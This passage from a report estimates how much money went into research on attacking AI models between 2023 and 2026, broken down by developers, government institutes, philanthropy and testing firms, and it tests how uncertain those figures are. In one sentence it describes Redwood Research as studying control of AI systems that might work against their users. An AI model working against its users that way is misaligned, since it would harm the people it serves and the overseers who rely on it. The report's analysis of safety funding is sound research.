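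The low in-house figure counts Anthropic alone. The high figure assumes that OpenAI and Google each spent as much as Anthropic's high estimate, and it leaves out every other developer. The central figure is 1.7 times Anthropic's own central estimate of $58m. The 2023 overview of AI safety funding supports a similar factor, because Anthropic accounted for about half of the spending it estimated for four companies' safety teams. Counting only Anthropic in the central in-house figure would reduce the central narrow total to about $107m.

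### The shares behind the table

The next table applies the counting rule to each source of money.

| Money | Sum before shares | Time share | Narrow share | Wide share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grants to FAR.AI and Palisade | $60.9m | 69% | 5–35% | 18–61% |
| Open Philanthropy's 2025 call | $40m | 71–100% | 2–15% | 24–33% |
| Six small grants | $1.1m | 81% | 0–32% | 24–89% |
| SFF, Schmidt Sciences and Manifund | $125m | 100% | 2–10% | Same as narrow |
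| Long-Term Future Fund | $35m | 100% | 0–5% | Same as narrow |
| OpenAI Foundation, AI resilience | $130m | 25% | 1–8% | Same as narrow |
| UK AI Security Institute | $219m–$287m | 100% | 3–17% | 40–70% |
| CAISI | $30m | 100% | 3–17% | 40–70% |
| Canada and Australia | C$50m and A$29.9m | 40% and 25% | 3–17% | 40–70% |
| EU tender | €9.08m | 31–92% | 0–10% | 42–100% |
| AI Safety Fund | $9.2m | 100% | 0–25% | 48–80% |
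| Anthropic's compute, 2026 | $14.6bn–$20bn | 100% | 0.03–0.42% | 0.3–2.1% |
| Anthropic's red team, 2026 | $6m–$150m | 100% | 50% | All of a larger team, $30m–$375m |
| Testing firms | About $440m raised | 48–59% | 2–18% | 20–67% |

A time share of 100% means either that the sum covers only 2023 to 2026 or that its dates are unknown. The table does not list Anthropic's $55,000, which counts in full, or about $0.6m in other rewards, prizes and grants that developers offered, which counts only in the high columns.

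The $125m for smaller funders is new. The earlier estimate of $1m to $5m covered only 2025, and this one adds the SFF's totals for 2023 and 2024. It leaves out 2026 because the SFF published its main recommendations only on 30 September and the recipients will spend most of that money later. None of the earlier figures separates these funders' support for defences, so their wide share is the same as their narrow share and is probably too low.

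### Money counted once

Some known transfers would otherwise appear twice:

- **FAR.AI's regrants.** The $12m from Open Philanthropy stays in the philanthropy row, and the university grants that FAR.AI made from it stay out.
- **The Alignment Project.** The table leaves out the project's separate line because of its overlap with the government budgets. This takes $1.8m off the high narrow estimate and $3.6m off the high wide one.
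- **Palisade's 2025 grant.** It may have come through Open Philanthropy's call, so the high estimates for philanthropy are $0.7m lower on the narrow count and $1.6m lower on the wide one.
- **Fees to testing firms.** The row for firms includes only investors' money, so the fees that developers pay them appear only in the developers' costs.

Some transfers are too small or too poorly recorded to subtract. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists 331 grants by the platform's regrantors, totalling $5.1m, and some of that money may have come from funders already in the table. But even if everything Manifund gave in 2025 came from those funders, the high narrow estimate would fall by only $0.6m.

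Adding the SFF's 2026 grants would increase the overlap. Manifund reports that Dustin Moskovitz, the main donor behind Coefficient Giving, is funding $29.03m of the SFF's main round that year, and Jaan Tallinn $34.10m. Adding up what donors gave and then what their funds granted would count Moskovitz's $29m twice.

### Combining the rows

Adding all the low estimates gives $30m, and adding all the high estimates gives $950m. The true total would be at either end only if every row were wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent, some will cancel out. A simulation allows for this by drawing a value for each row from its range, adding the values, and repeating this thousands of times. Most of the resulting totals fall within a narrower range.

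A formula gives nearly the same answer without a computer. If the half-width of a range is half the distance between its low and its high, then for independent rows:

Half-width of total = √(w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ²)

The simulation in the 2023 overview provides a test of the formula. The overview's ranges for four companies have half-widths of $6.7m, $8.55m, $12.9m and $2.15m. Adding these gives $30.3m, while the formula gives $17.0m. The simulated range of $19m to $54m has a half-width of $17.5m.

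The ranges in the main table are lopsided, so the formula has to be run twice, once with the distances from each central figure to its low and once with the distances to its high. The narrow range becomes $60m to $860m. The high end barely moves because in-house work accounts for 99% of the sum of the squared distances to the highs.

The in-house range is itself too wide, for the same reason. Its high end needs a large red team, expensive staff, a large share of compute and three equal developers all at once. For quantities that multiply each other, the formula works on ratios:

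k = exp(√((ln k₁)² + (ln k₂)² + …))

Each k is the factor between the centre of a range and either end. Anthropic's red team could be 3.16 times larger or smaller than the central estimate of 32 people, and the cost per person could be 1.58 times higher or lower. Together these could put staff costs out by a factor of 5, but if the errors are independent, the formula gives a factor of 3.45. Applying the formula to the in-house assumptions narrows the range in that row to between $42m and $307m.

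| Assumption about errors | Narrow total | Wide total |
|---|---|---|
| All errors go the same way | $30m–$950m | $0.29bn–$4.3bn |
| Rows are independent | $60m–$860m | $0.40bn–$4.1bn |
| In-house assumptions are independent too | $90m–$360m | $0.59bn–$1.9bn |

Some of the errors are clearly not independent. Most importantly, every row uses the same definition of attack research. If five equal rows each had an independent error of 50%, the total would typically be off by about 22%. If the definition made all five rows 50% too high, the total would also be 50% too high.

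This could easily happen with routine pre-release tests, because treating them as research would move part of the work of the UK institute, the developers and the testing firms into the narrow count at the same time.

Several rows also use shares taken from other rows. The estimate applies the British shares to CAISI, Canada and Australia, and FAR.AI's range of 5% to 40% to Palisade and to Anthropic's spending in 2023. It applies Anthropic's proportions to OpenAI and Google. The range of $90m to $360m is therefore too narrow, but the total would reach $30m or $950m only if every guess were wrong in the same direction.

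### Which assumption matters most

The next table starts from a narrow total of $150m and changes one assumption at a time, leaving the others at their central values. Results are rounded to the nearest $5m.

| Assumption | Range tried | Narrow total |
|---|---|---|
| Part of safety compute used for new attacks | 1–10% | $115m–$255m |
| People in Anthropic's red team, 2026 | 10–100 | $120m–$235m |
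| Developers that spend as much as Anthropic | 1–3 | $105m–$225m |
| Attack share at government institutes | 3–17% | $135m–$180m |
| Cost per person at developers | $0.6m–$1.5m | $135m–$175m |
| Attack share of testing firms' research | 5–25% or 20–60% | $145m–$165m |
| Attack share at FAR.AI and Palisade | 5–40% | $150m–$155m |

The total depends most on the share of safety compute, which changes it by about $140m. The size of the red team and the number of comparable developers each change it by nearly $120m. Only developers know the first two figures. Better descriptions of philanthropic grants would be much easier to get, but even exact shares for FAR.AI and Palisade would change the total by less than $10m.

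Changing the definition has a larger effect than any of these. Moving from the narrow count to the wide one raises the central total from $150m to $960m, and over 70% of the increase comes from developers' in-house work.

### Check against philanthropic money

The estimate for philanthropy must be smaller than total philanthropic giving to AI safety. That giving was about $80m in 2023 and at least $209m in 2024, counting only Coefficient Giving and the SFF, and the working ceiling for 2025 was $610m. These add up to about $900m. The central estimate for attack research is 1.6% of that total, and the high estimate is 4.1%. Splitting Open Philanthropy's 2025 call equally among its topics would give jailbreaks just under 5%.

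This test can rule out an estimate that is far too high, but not one that is too low. The $900m also includes some money for other causes. AI received about 86% of the SFF's 2025 funding, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, so about $5m of that year's total went to other causes.

Missing grants are probably a bigger problem. A commenter on *Historical EA funding data*, a collection of figures on giving in the effective altruism movement, suggested that Open Philanthropy's database might be missing up to half of its 2025 spending on global catastrophic risks. Coefficient Giving has since added grants, but Manifund lists some that were still missing in November 2026. One is a grant of more than $70m over two years to Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep control of AI systems that might work against their users.

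If Redwood's grant began in September 2026, about $12m of it falls within the period. Applying FAR.AI's shares would put $0.6m to $4.7m of that in the narrow count. Doubling everything attributed to Coefficient Giving would add about $8m to the central total, or roughly 5%. Gaps in the grant lists would therefore change the total fairly little, mainly because philanthropy is a small part of it.

### Check against the number of researchers

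The other check is whether there were enough people to do the work. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* counted about 600 full-time technical AI safety researchers in 2025, so the table below converts that year's spending estimate into full-time jobs.

| Source | Conversion | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' in-house work | Half the 2026 red team, half their time, 1.7 or 3 developers | 14 | 75 |
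| Governments | 7% or 17% of the UK institute's 100 technical staff, plus a fifth for other countries | 9 | 20 |
| Philanthropy | A quarter of the four-year sum, at $350,000 per person | 10 | 26 |
| Investor-funded firms | A quarter of the four-year sum, at $350,000 per person | 9 | 33 |
| Total | | 42 | 154 |

The $350,000 is halfway between the costs per person that the 2023 overview used for Conjecture and Google DeepMind. The table leaves out bounties because most people who try for them have other jobs.

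The central estimate implies about 42 people, or 7% of the 600 people in the field. That is plausible for one line of work alongside interpretability, evaluations and alignment. The high estimate implies 154 people, or about a quarter of the field, which looks too high even though 600 is probably an undercount.

Headcount gives little information about compute, which makes up more than half of the central estimate for Anthropic in 2026. The total is also most sensitive to the assumed share of safety compute, which the headcount check does little to test.

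The same work also costs different amounts at different employers. The Star reports that many staff at the British institute gave up pay packages worth millions at AI companies. If one of them moved to a developer and did the same research, recorded spending on attack research would rise even though the amount of research stayed the same.

### What can be divided by year

Only three parts of the estimate have enough dates to break down by year, and even those have to combine 2023 and 2024. This is because the British budget for those two years is a single range, and Anthropic's 2024 figure is an interpolation between 2023 and 2025.

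| Period | Anthropic, in-house | UK AI Security Institute | Four dated grants to FAR.AI and Palisade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 and 2024 | $1.4m–$42m | $1.9m–$20m | $0.3m–$1.1m |
| 2025 | $3.7m–$68m | $2.2m–$14m | $0.6m–$3.5m |
| 2026 | $7.4m–$159m | $2.5m–$15m | $1.0m–$6.1m |

All the counts are narrow. The grants are the $28.7m and $12m awarded to FAR.AI, FAR.AI's 2024 general support, and Palisade's 2025 general support. The calculation spreads each grant evenly over its known or assumed duration.

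Anthropic's estimated spending about doubles from 2025 to 2026, in line with the earlier assumptions about its staff and compute. The British figures hardly change because the institute's funding was nearly level and the estimate uses the same attack share throughout, although the institute may have built up its red team gradually.

Paper counts also suggest that the wider field grew quickly. *A genealogy of AI safety* found 890 AI safety papers from 2023, 2,191 from 2024 and 3,813 from 2025, counting each paper once. The count doesn't separate out attack research, so it can't replace the missing yearly figures.

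The other rows give dates for announcements but not spending. The same dataset lists the AI Safety Fund's two rounds under November 2024 and December 2025, and recipients of the later round probably spent most of their grants in 2026.
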